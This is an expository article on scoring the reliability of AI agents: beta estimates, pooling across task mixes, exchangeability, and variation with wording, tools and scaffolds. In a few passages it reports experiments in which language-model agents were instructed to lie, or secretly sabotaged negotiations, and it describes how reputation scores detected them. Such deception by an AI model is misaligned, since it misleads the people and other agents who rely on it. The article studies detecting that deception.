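# Estimating the reliability of AI agents whose competence varies by task and context

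## What it means to score an agent's reliability

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, running code, sending messages or booking a flight. An agent's reliability is the probability that it correctly completes a given kind of task in a given setting. People and programs that hand work to agents estimate this probability from experience, much as online buyers judge a seller by past sales. The classical method needs only a count of good and bad outcomes.

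Suppose a coordinating program has to assign a task, such as reconciling two months of invoices, to one of three agents, using only a list of their past tasks and how each one ended. Agent A completed 80 of 100 tasks correctly, agent B 8 of 10, and agent C all 3 of its tasks. Ranking them by success rate alone seems wrong because it ignores how much evidence there is for each agent. C would come first with 100% on only three tasks, and A and B would tie at 80% even though A's rate is based on ten times as many tasks.

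The names A, B and C each refer to an agent, which consists of a language model, a scaffold, standing instructions and tools. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the program around the model that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A name like "invoice assistant" therefore doesn't specify much about the agent. Its operator can switch it to a cheaper model, add a line to its instructions or remove a spreadsheet tool without renaming it, and any of these changes may affect its chance of success.

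Even when every part is held fixed, the outcome varies because a language model's output differs from run to run. Anthropic warns that an agent may fail a task today that it passed yesterday. This is why we describe an agent by a probability of success, even on a single task.

### The beta estimate

The agent's true success rate, θ (theta), is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. The Bayesian method represents uncertainty about θ as a curve over that range, higher where a value is more plausible. Before any evidence, the curve is flat, so a rate of 0.1 is as plausible as 0.9. Statisticians call this starting curve the prior, and they call the flat one Beta(1, 1).

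Now add the records. A record is one past task with its circumstances and its outcome, though the method uses only the outcome. If the success rate were θ, a particular run of s successes and f failures would have probability θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result so that the area under the curve is 1. Because the prior is flat, the multiplication leaves the shape θ^s × (1 − θ)^f, and the curve with that shape is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). This new curve is the posterior. Its mean is the beta estimate:

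(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The score is the probability that the next task succeeds, given a flat prior and the counts of past successes and failures. It equals the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. An agent with no records scores 0.5, a single success raises that to 2/3, and a single failure lowers it to 1/3. The program doesn't need to keep the individual records, because it can update a running count of successes or failures after each task.

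For agent B, with 8 successes and 2 failures, the posterior is Beta(9, 3) and the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. For agent A, with 80 successes and 20 failures, the posterior is Beta(81, 21) and the estimate is 81/102, or about 0.79. The imaginary failure lowers B's estimate much more than A's. The two posteriors differ more in their width, which is usually reported as a 95% credible interval. This range contains θ with probability 0.95 according to the posterior, with 2.5% on each side.

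| Agent | Successes | Beta estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ is within 0.1 of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.99 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.58 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.42 |

From B to A the interval narrows from 0.46 to 0.16, to about a third of its width. The width falls roughly with the square root of the number of records, so narrowing it to a third again would take about a thousand records. If the program compares only the estimates, agent C still ranks slightly highest. The intervals are a reason to doubt that ranking, because C's true rate could easily be 0.5 and A's almost certainly is not. The last column gives a confidence measure from *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a model of trust between software agents that belong to different organisations. In TRAVOS, an agent whose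 confidence falls below a set minimum asks other agents for their records before it decides.

There is good evidence for preferring this beta interval to the one in most textbooks, which is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of results on tests of 3 to 100 questions, with known success rates, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time. On a perfect score, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, whereas for 10 successes in 10 the beta interval runs from 72% to just under 100%. The simulation drew its true rates from the same flat prior that the beta interval assumes, which somewhat favors that interval.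 But the Wilson score interval, an older formula that uses no prior, also did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

### One rate behind every record

All of this arithmetic depends on every record being a draw from the same θ. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) makes this assumption explicit for a network of computers that share files or relay one another's messages. Each computer models any other as misbehaving with some fixed probability θ, independently from one observation to the next.

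Most of the problems come from assuming that the agent's chance of success is fixed. If agent A's hundred tasks were 50 spreadsheets, of which it got 48 right, and 50 contracts, of which it got 32 right, the total would still be 80 of 100, and the beta estimate would still be 0.79 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.87. But the observed rates would be 96% on spreadsheets and 64% on contracts, both outside the interval. The 0.79 estimate is a fair forecast for a future batch with the same half-and-half mix, but it is much too high for a single contract. More records in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 0.79 without making the estimate accurate for either kind of task.

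Task outcomes may also not be independent. If ten tasks in a row fail because the same tool is down, the formula counts ten independent failures instead of one, and the interval comes out too narrow.

The beta estimate came to software agents from online trade. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed it for sites such as eBay, with positive and negative feedback as s and f, so a seller with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8. A half-satisfactory sale can add 0.5 to each count, and a forgetting factor gives older feedback less weight, since a seller may change. The paper also recounts how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. Even the honest sales were poor evidence about the painting. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving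 feedback more weight when the transaction is worth more, which makes it harder to build a good reputation through small sales but still leaves each seller with a single score.

Teacy and colleagues went further and limited their model to interactions under similar obligations. They reason that an agent may behave differently when the service changes, so its record on one service is best kept separate from its record on another. They add that other people's experience can be counted only if the agent performs similarly for everyone it deals with. This is a strong condition for an agent built on a language model, because two users seldom write the same request or connect the same tools.

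### Single rates for language-model agents

The one-rate form is still in use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, present RAPS, a system that lets several language-model agents work on a problem without a central planner. An agent posts its message, and a matching step sends the message on to agents whose instructions fit its content. Before that happens, a reputation layer removes agents with a bad history. Each agent keeps a beta count for every peer it deals with, starting from Beta(1, 1), and a language-model check labels each message from a peer 0 if it is useful and 1 if it contains something like a factual error or a misuse of a tool. The scale therefore runs the other way from the one above: a low mean is good. The other departure is that RAPS discounts old evidence. Writing x for the running count of bad messages,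 y for the count of good ones and o for the new label, the update is

x ← 0.9x + o  and  y ← 0.9y + (1 − o).

RAPS adapts a scheme by Buchegger and Le Boudec, whose rule of thumb is to set the multiplier to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour should stay steady. A multiplier of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a memory of about ten messages. RAPS stops sending work to a peer once the peer's mean reaches 0.7. Without reports from other agents, which RAPS can add at reduced weight, a newcomer reaches this threshold after two bad messages in a row (the mean goes from 0.5 to 0.68 to 0.77), and a peer with a long clean history reaches it after twelve.

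Li and colleagues tested RAPS, which keeps one reputation number per peer, on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. When three of the five agents were instructed to lie, the system answered 83.0% of the questions correctly with the reputation layer and 33.3% without it. When all five were honest, the figures were 88.2% and 86.9%, a gap of two questions. The reputation layer probably helped more against liars because an agent told to mislead is bad at everything, and a single θ can describe that. The honest agents had the roles of doctor, economist, mathematician, programmer and general expert, so differences among them would depend on the subject, which the reputation count does not track. RAPS leaves the fit between agent and subject to its matching step, which compares a message with an agent's instructions without using the agent's past results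 on that subject.

RAPS also shows that an agent can change while its peers keep adding to the same count under its name. Its agents rewrite their own instructions as they work. In one example, a "mathematical analyst" becomes a specialist in problems about distance, speed and time one message later. By the definition above, this is a changed agent, and its reliability may also have changed.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) uses the beta estimate across a longer history. The same five language-model agents negotiated twenty times in a row, over different terms each time, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. After every game, each agent counted each counterpart's good and bad conduct in the transcript, such as keeping a commitment or dropping a condition and then reviving it. Ordinary code scaled those counts to one unit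 of evidence per game, multiplied older evidence by 0.9 and computed the mean from a flat prior. Each agent carried one score per counterpart from game to game and used no other memory of earlier games in its decisions.

In the main setting, for the two models on which the study concentrates, the saboteur scored strictly below every honest party in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. The scores are harder to interpret as probabilities. Honest parties ended with scores of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur with 0.42 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 at which everyone started, although it worked against agreement in every game. Sarker and colleagues attribute this to the agents reporting far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the others. A score can therefore rank agents correctly and still be a poor estimate of how likely one of them is to do what is wanted. What a score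 means depends on what is counted as a success, and in both of these systems a language model decides that.

Discounting also limits how certain a score can become. With a multiplier of 0.9, the total evidence in the negotiation study can never reach ten units, which keeps every score between 1/12 and 11/12. If a counterpart's conduct is consistently four-fifths good, its posterior approaches Beta(9, 3), the same as agent B's after ten tasks, and even a thousand games would not make it narrower. The designers accept a permanently wide curve because they doubt that θ stays constant, and there are three reasons to doubt this for agents built on language models.

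Reliability depends first on the task. An agent can be dependable on one kind of work and poor on another, so the memory-sharing system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a separate trust score for each agent in each domain. Reliability also depends on the setting, because the wording of a request and the available tools can change the result even when the task is the same. Finally, the company that serves the model can alter or replace it without telling anyone. After such a silent update, the agent keeps its name, but its records describe the earlier version.

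## When one success rate per agent is enough

A single success rate can be worth estimating even when an agent is much better at some tasks than at others. Someone about to give an agent the next thousand support tickets, whatever their topics, mainly needs to know how many the agent will get wrong. A pooled estimate, which is one success rate for all of an agent's records regardless of context, is enough for that if the new tickets resemble the old ones. It doesn't distinguish easy tickets from hard ones, and it can be badly wrong if the kinds of ticket change.

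### When the order of records carries no information

Statisticians call a sequence of outcomes exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability, so only the number of successes matters. The beta estimate treats an agent's records as exchangeable. With a flat prior, the probability of success, success, failure is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of failure, success, success is the same, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

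Exchangeable outcomes are usually not independent. In the first sequence, the probability of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success, because that success is evidence about the agent. If the probability stayed at 1/2, we could not learn about the agent from its record.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what follows from this judgement. His 1929 proof, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) recounts, covered outcomes that take only the values 0 and 1. If an infinite sequence of such outcomes is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular run of s successes and f failures has probability

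∫ θ^s × (1 − θ)^f dμ(θ).

The integral is an average of θ^s × (1 − θ)^f over all possible values of θ, weighted by μ. The outcomes therefore have the same probabilities as if the agent had one fixed, unknown success rate with prior μ and each task were an independent draw. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) loosely describes this as a "mixture" of independent sequences. Aldous points out in *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) that putting a prior on an unknown distribution is logically equivalent to assuming exchangeability. Anyone who scores an agent with a single θ therefore assumes, perhaps without meaning to, that the order of its records carries no information.

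The theorem doesn't supply the prior, so the beta estimate also requires choosing a flat μ. That choice matters less as records accumulate, because under mild conditions the posterior concentrates around the observed success rate (*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, 2023).

The theorem can fail for a finite sequence of tasks. Suppose an agent has two tasks and enough search quota for only one, each task is equally likely to get the quota, and the agent succeeds only on the task that gets it. Success then failure is as probable as failure then success, so the pair is exchangeable. But no prior on a single success rate θ fits these outcomes, because two successes never happen, which would require θ to be 0, and two failures never happen, which would require θ to be 1. This is a minor worry for an agent with an open-ended stream of work, but it can matter when a few tasks compete for a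 fixed resource.

Whether records are exchangeable also depends on what the observer knows. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti meant exchangeability to express someone's information, not a physical property of the sequence. A program given only outcomes may have no basis for treating an agent's third record differently from its eightieth. It may well have one if it is also told that the third task was a spreadsheet and the eightieth a contract.

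### A steady mix of tasks

People often take it for granted that a single rate is wrong whenever success varies by context. It isn't, provided that the contexts arrive at random in fixed shares. Let w_c be the share of tasks that come from context c, and θ_c the agent's success rate there. Before anyone looks at the next task, its chance of success is

Σ w_c θ_c,

the average of the rates weighted by the task mix. Every task has this same chance, because every task is a fresh draw from the same mix. The outcomes are therefore exchangeable for anyone who ignores the contexts, and the θ in de Finetti's theorem is the weighted average.

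Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of type A tasks and 25% of type B tasks, and four-fifths of its work is type A. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.69. The pooled estimate will settle at 0.69, which is the correct forecast for the share of successes in the next thousand tasks, even though the agent's success rate differs so much between the two types.

A pooled rate gives the same forecast for every task. Suppose that a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, and holding a task back for a person is worth 0. At a pooled rate of 0.69, handing over every task looks worthwhile, and it gains an average of 69 − 31 = 38 per hundred tasks. Handing over only the type A tasks among them gains 64 − 16 = 48. The pooled rate was accurate in both cases, but the program could not use it to find the better policy.

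### When the mix changes

Now suppose the program has 100 records for this agent, 80 of type A and 20 of type B, and the agent succeeded exactly as often as expected on each type. It has 64 + 5 = 69 successes, so the posterior is Beta(70, 32), the estimate is 0.69 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.77. If type B then grows to four-fifths of the work, the agent's success rate on each type stays the same, but its true rate on the new mix is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36, far below the bottom of the interval.

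A longer history would have made this worse. With a thousand records in the old proportions, the interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.72, still around the wrong value, because it accounts only for sampling error within the old mix. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that in testing generally, more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but don't correct an unrepresentative mix.

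New records lower the estimate, but slowly. After a hundred tasks in the new mix, of which only 36 succeeded, the estimate is still 0.52. Lowering it to 0.40 takes about 730 new tasks, or more than 7,200 if the agent started with a thousand old records. Discounting old evidence, as RAPS does, shortens the delay but keeps the interval permanently wide.

Here the order of the records does matter. The agent succeeded on 69 of the first hundred tasks and 36 of the second hundred, and shuffling them together would hide the change. Comparing early records with late ones is therefore an easy way to check a pooled estimate. The comparison can't identify the cause, because a drop of this size could also mean that the agent has become worse. A program that had recorded each task's type could show that the agent still got 80% of A and 25% of B right, and could calculate the new overall rate once it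 had the new shares of A and B.

### Agents that get different work

Comparing two agents by their pooled rates can go wrong even if neither agent's mix ever changes. Agents X and Y have each done a hundred tasks:

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Y | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

X has the higher success rate on both easy and hard tasks, yet Y is 30 points ahead overall. Their beta intervals, about 0.36 to 0.55 for X and 0.66 to 0.82 for Y, don't overlap. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the 90% or the 30% precisely, but the reversal isn't due to chance. A hundred times as many records in the same proportions would make all four estimates precise, but the overall ranking would be just as misleading.

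This is Simpson's paradox, which takes its name from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson had described it in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains it through weighted averages. Hard tasks have a weight of 0.9 in X's 45% and 0.1 in Y's 75%, so the totals depend mostly on which tasks each agent got. On any mix of tasks given to both agents, X would score 10 points higher than Y. If half the tasks were hard, for instance, X would score 65% and Y 55%. The encyclopedia gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic with the same structure, in which early data showed a higher fatality rate in Italy than in China overall, but a higher rate in China within every age group.

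A reversal can't happen if the kind of task is unrelated to which agent gets it, so assigning tasks at random prevents it. It also can't happen if one agent's success rate in its worst context is higher than the other's in its best, because no choice of weights can then change their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites simulations in which reversals appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, but cautions that this figure depends on the sampling assumptions. Those assumptions seem a poor fit for delegated work, because a coordinator that has learned to trust X will tend to send X the hard tasks, which lowers X's overall success rate.

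### Reliability for a stated pattern of use

Software engineers met this problem long before language models, and they tied every reliability figure to a pattern of use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call this pattern the operational profile, which lists the inputs a program receives and how often each occurs. A program may fail every time on one input and never on another, so its failure rate depends on how often users supply the input that fails. Two groups of users can therefore see different failure rates from identical code.

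In the simplest model that Musa and Ackerman describe, the expected number of failures is a constant rate multiplied by the program's running time. The model applies only while the software and its operational profile stay the same. To measure the rate, testers choose test cases in proportion to their frequency in use. Musa's StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, gives the example of a call-forwarding service. Processing fax calls made up 17% of the service's operations, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. For checking a supplier's reliability claim, Musa and Ackerman have the buyer and supplier agree on a profile and then draw the test runs from it at random.

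Weighting faults by use can change which ones matter most. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) calculated how much a reliability claim can weaken when a program's pattern of use changes. In one example, a small program has an opening block followed by two branches, all of the same length. If testers send 99% of their runs down one branch and users later split evenly between the two, the worst-case bound on the program's failure rate rises to about 17 times its original value, almost entirely because of the branch that the testers hardly ran.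 If the testers split their runs evenly and users favor one branch 99 to 1, the bound doesn't change. Bishop's model makes assumptions about program code, such as an equal chance of a fault in every line, that have no obvious counterpart in a language model. But an agent's record can also contain very little evidence about a kind of task that later becomes common.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) have since applied the operational profile to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which weights reliability by usage. In their evaluation, as Zhao reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its reliability at reading comprehension therefore depends on the user's mix of questions. A user whose questions were four-fifths of the first kind would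 see about 84% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%.

The same calculation works for agents. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read images of European Chemicals Agency web pages and return the hazard codes listed for a substance. They estimated one failure rate for substances with a single code and another for substances with several, then weighted the rates by an assumed mix of 20% single-code and 80% multiple-code substances. An agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, failed in none of its 20 runs on single-code substances and in 30 of its 70 runs on the others. At those raw rates, it would succeed 66% of the time on the assumed mix and 91% of the time if the shares were reversed.

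### Which tasks belong together

A task mix requires a list of contexts, and there are many ways to draw one up. Suppose an agent has handled 90% of contracts correctly but only 40% of Spanish-language documents, and its next task is its first Spanish contract. Both percentages are accurate and both groups include the task, but together the percentages put almost no limit on the success rate for Spanish contracts. Choosing a narrower group doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest group that fits the task is the task itself, which has no record.

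Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says it arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the problem, including the subjectivist one, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. People usually raise it as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Using Bayesian methods therefore doesn't remove the problem for the coordinating program, because its posterior for θ still depends on which records it counts.

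De Finetti would probably not have been troubled by this. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), he did not think rationality requires exchangeability, and he considered a rule for learning from counts justified only relative to a judgement that the cases are exchangeable. For cases of several types he studied a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability. Swapping two spreadsheet results, or two contract results, then leaves the probability of the whole record unchanged, but swapping a spreadsheet result with a contract result may change it. A second representation theorem gives each type its own unknown success rate, with one joint prior over all the rates. The prior can relate the rates, so success on spreadsheets may still be some evidence about contracts. De Finetti saw this as a form of reasoning by analogy.

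In practice, the program needs only a partition that gives good forecasts, even though none of this identifies the correct one. It can check the forecasts against later outcomes. A common measure is the squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)² with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. For the agent with rates of 80% and 25%, on the original mix, forecasting 0.69 for every task gives an expected squared error of 0.214. Forecasting 0.80 for type A and 0.25 for type B reduces it to 0.166. The improvement, 0.048, equals the variance of the success rate across tasks, so dividing tasks into groups with equal rates (those that arrived on odd and even days, say) would not reduce the error. In practice it would make the forecasts slightly worse, because each rate would be estimated from fewer records.

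If two partitions give very different forecasts for the same group of tasks, at least one of them is wrong about that group on average, and the outcomes of a batch of those tasks will show which. The quickest way to choose between 90% and 40% for the Spanish contracts is to run the agent on some of them and check the results.

The hazard-code study shows that a partition that sounds sensible can still be too coarse. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of only nine substances. All 30 of the Qwen agent's failures came from three substances, on which it failed every time. For a new substance with several codes, the evidence is therefore closer to three failures in seven than to 30 in 70, which is the same observed rate with much more uncertainty. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the range for the agent's failure rate on the assumed mix widened from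 0.34–0.38 to 0.33–0.56.

A partition also has to use information that is available to the program before it delegates. The number of hazard codes doesn't qualify, because it is part of the answer the agent has to find. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a real deployment would need a stand-in such as the size of the molecule.

### When to pool

Pooling an agent's results into one success rate makes the most sense for decisions about a whole stream of work, such as how many people to hire to fix the agent's mistakes. The future mix of work then has to match the mix in the records. Test suites often don't match future work, because their designers choose difficult cases on purpose. Zhao compares such suites to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the hardest maneuvers, rather than to a driving exam meant to resemble ordinary driving.

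The match matters less if the agent does about equally well everywhere. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the rates it combines, so if an agent's rates run from 0.78 to 0.84, its overall rate will stay in that range whatever the mix. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) similarly reports that, across 19 language-model benchmarks, removing questions from overrepresented subject areas shifted overall scores substantially where performance was uneven and comparatively little where it was even.

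When an agent has few records, one overall success rate may forecast better than a separate rate for each context. Splitting a dozen records by context, for example, may leave only two or three in each group. An overall rate may also be the best option when the program can't recognize the context in advance. For ranking agents, a pooled rate is fair if they all worked on the same tasks or received tasks at random.

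Even with a steady mix, the plain beta interval depends on further assumptions, which Zhao lists for the simplest kind of reliability test. The tasks must be independent draws from the same profile, the system must keep a fixed configuration and reset between tasks, and outcomes must be judged accurately. An agent that remembers earlier tasks, for example, would violate these assumptions.

Storing the context of each task is worthwhile even while the program uses only the pooled rate. If the mix of contexts later changes, the program can compute the rate for each context from its existing records and weight those rates by the new shares.

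## How much success varies with task, prompt, tools and repetition

Current agents are far from equally good at everything they do. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents in their daily work, and the company estimates how often these agents finish a task without human help. From 1 August to 18 October 2026, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems. It was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied with the length of the task:

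| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The two types of work differ by 54 points, and the two lengths in October differ by 11. The comparison is loose because writing serving code may also take longer than checking a training run.

These figures pool every agent that the researchers used, so they don't give the reliability of any one agent. The researchers also chose what to delegate. If they had seen agents fail at serving code and kept the hardest jobs for themselves, 25% would overestimate agents' success at serving code in general. If they delegated jobs that agents would probably fail because trying took little effort, 25% would be an underestimate. Their choices may also have changed since March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that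 the task mix shifted, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

Judging success is also difficult. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described using an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and leaving uncertain outcomes out of the rates. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate without help was less than half the overall rate for tasks of that length. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so some of these details may not apply to them.

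### Reworded requests, failing tools and changed formats

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a way to score them, so researchers who use one don't choose which tasks to delegate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

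Each agent attempted every task as written five times. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and altered the names and data formats the tools used. For each change, the robustness score is the success rate after the change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. At a score of 0.76, an agent that completes half of the original requests completes 38% of the reworded ones.

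Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the study's latest results, including models released in 2026:

| Change | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered tool formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when tools failed, but only two did so when the request was reworded. Even the five agents that completed more than 70% of tasks kept between 84% and 95% of their normal success rate on reworded requests.

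Small losses under paraphrase may be due to chance. Because the ratio is capped at 1, chance can push a score below 1 but not above it, so even an agent unaffected by wording would tend to score slightly under 1. But the same cap applies to the test with failing tools, where eight agents scored 1.00, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain the larger losses under paraphrase.

Grading may also exaggerate the effect, for instance if an answer key rejects valid results. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of τ-bench airline tasks with the 26 sound ones. Success rates were significantly higher on the sound tasks, but robustness did not improve reliably across agents. Faulty answer keys therefore don't seem to be the main cause, at least on τ-bench. The comparison can't rule out that some paraphrases lost a detail of the original request, which would have made the task harder.

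A coordinating program's records show how well the agent does with requests worded the program's own way. If the program writes every request from one template, those records should be a fair guide to the next request from that template.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about wording and tools. They report that agents robust to changes in the prompt are systematically brittle to structural changes in the task. They tested agents on software repair, data transformation and function calling. The prompt changes affected only the request, such as a paraphrase or a translation into another language and back. The structural changes affected the environment, such as reordered database columns, renamed functions in the source code, or decoy functions added to the documentation.

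The two studies probably disagree because they changed the tools in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues changed only names and formats. In one of Raj and colleagues' changes, the agent had to retrieve the description of a software bug from a simulated issue tracker instead of receiving it directly. This adds a step that can fail. It also changes the agent's sequence of actions even when the repair succeeds. Raj and colleagues rely heavily on comparing these sequences, which can change a lot without a large drop in the success rate.

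Results on one benchmark were also a poor guide to results on the other. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University report that the same agent differed substantially between τ-bench and GAIA in consistency, robustness and the quality of its confidence ratings. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined score for these three qualities rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench make consistent behavior easier. However, they also used a different scaffold for each benchmark, which may explain some of the difference. The τ-bench scaffold gave the model a list of tools to call, while the GAIA scaffold ran it in a loop that alternates between reasoning and acting.

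### The scaffold and the set of tools

Changing the scaffold can halve an agent's success rate, even with the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples from several benchmarks. On a small set of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% with HAL Generalist, a general-purpose one. For GPT-5 at medium effort, the rates were 46% and 12%. In another example, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The examples were chosen to support the paper's argument that developers should disclose their scaffolds, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

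*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares results on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported bugs in real software projects. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Part of such a gap would appear even with the same scaffold. In the five cases where a team submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, the median gap between submissions was 5.4 points. The largest gap was between three submissions by the software company EPAM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks (40% to 63%). The scaffold had the same name each time, but EPAM's developers presumably kept changing it.

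Leaderboards can't cleanly separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the team behind it, because a team may tune its scaffold for one model and put much less work into another. Another problem is that many entries share neither their model nor their scaffold with any other entry. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated the ability of 166 coding agents and how much of the variation came from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. Across all 166, the scaffold accounted for 38%, but this figure depended mostly on the statistical model's prior assumptions. The estimates are more trustworthy for agents whose model was also tested in another scaffold and whose scaffold was also tested with another model. Among those, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%.

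Controlled experiments avoid these problems by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this on τ-bench with three models and four scaffolds. GPT-4o's success rate varied by up to 27 points between scaffolds, a difference of only four tasks, because each combination attempted 15 tasks once each. However, all three models did worst with the same scaffold, a loop of reasoning and acting, which makes a real effect more plausible.

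In a much larger experiment, the scaffold had almost no overall effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold made more difference to the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). One model, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the simplest scaffold and 1.3 million in one of the others.

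These results are compatible if the scaffold matters most when it lacks something the task needs. A command line may be enough for a strong model to read, search and edit files, so dedicated tools would mainly save effort. A general-purpose scaffold may handle a large software project badly in ways the model can't make up for. The experiment on 642 tasks also used recent models, and older ones may have needed more help.

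An agent's overall score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change greatly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent solves without improving its total, and that the size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Suppose one model scores 60% in scaffold H and 40% in scaffold K, and another scores 40% in H and 60% in K. Both scaffolds average 50% across the two models, but switching scaffolds changes each model's score by 20 points.

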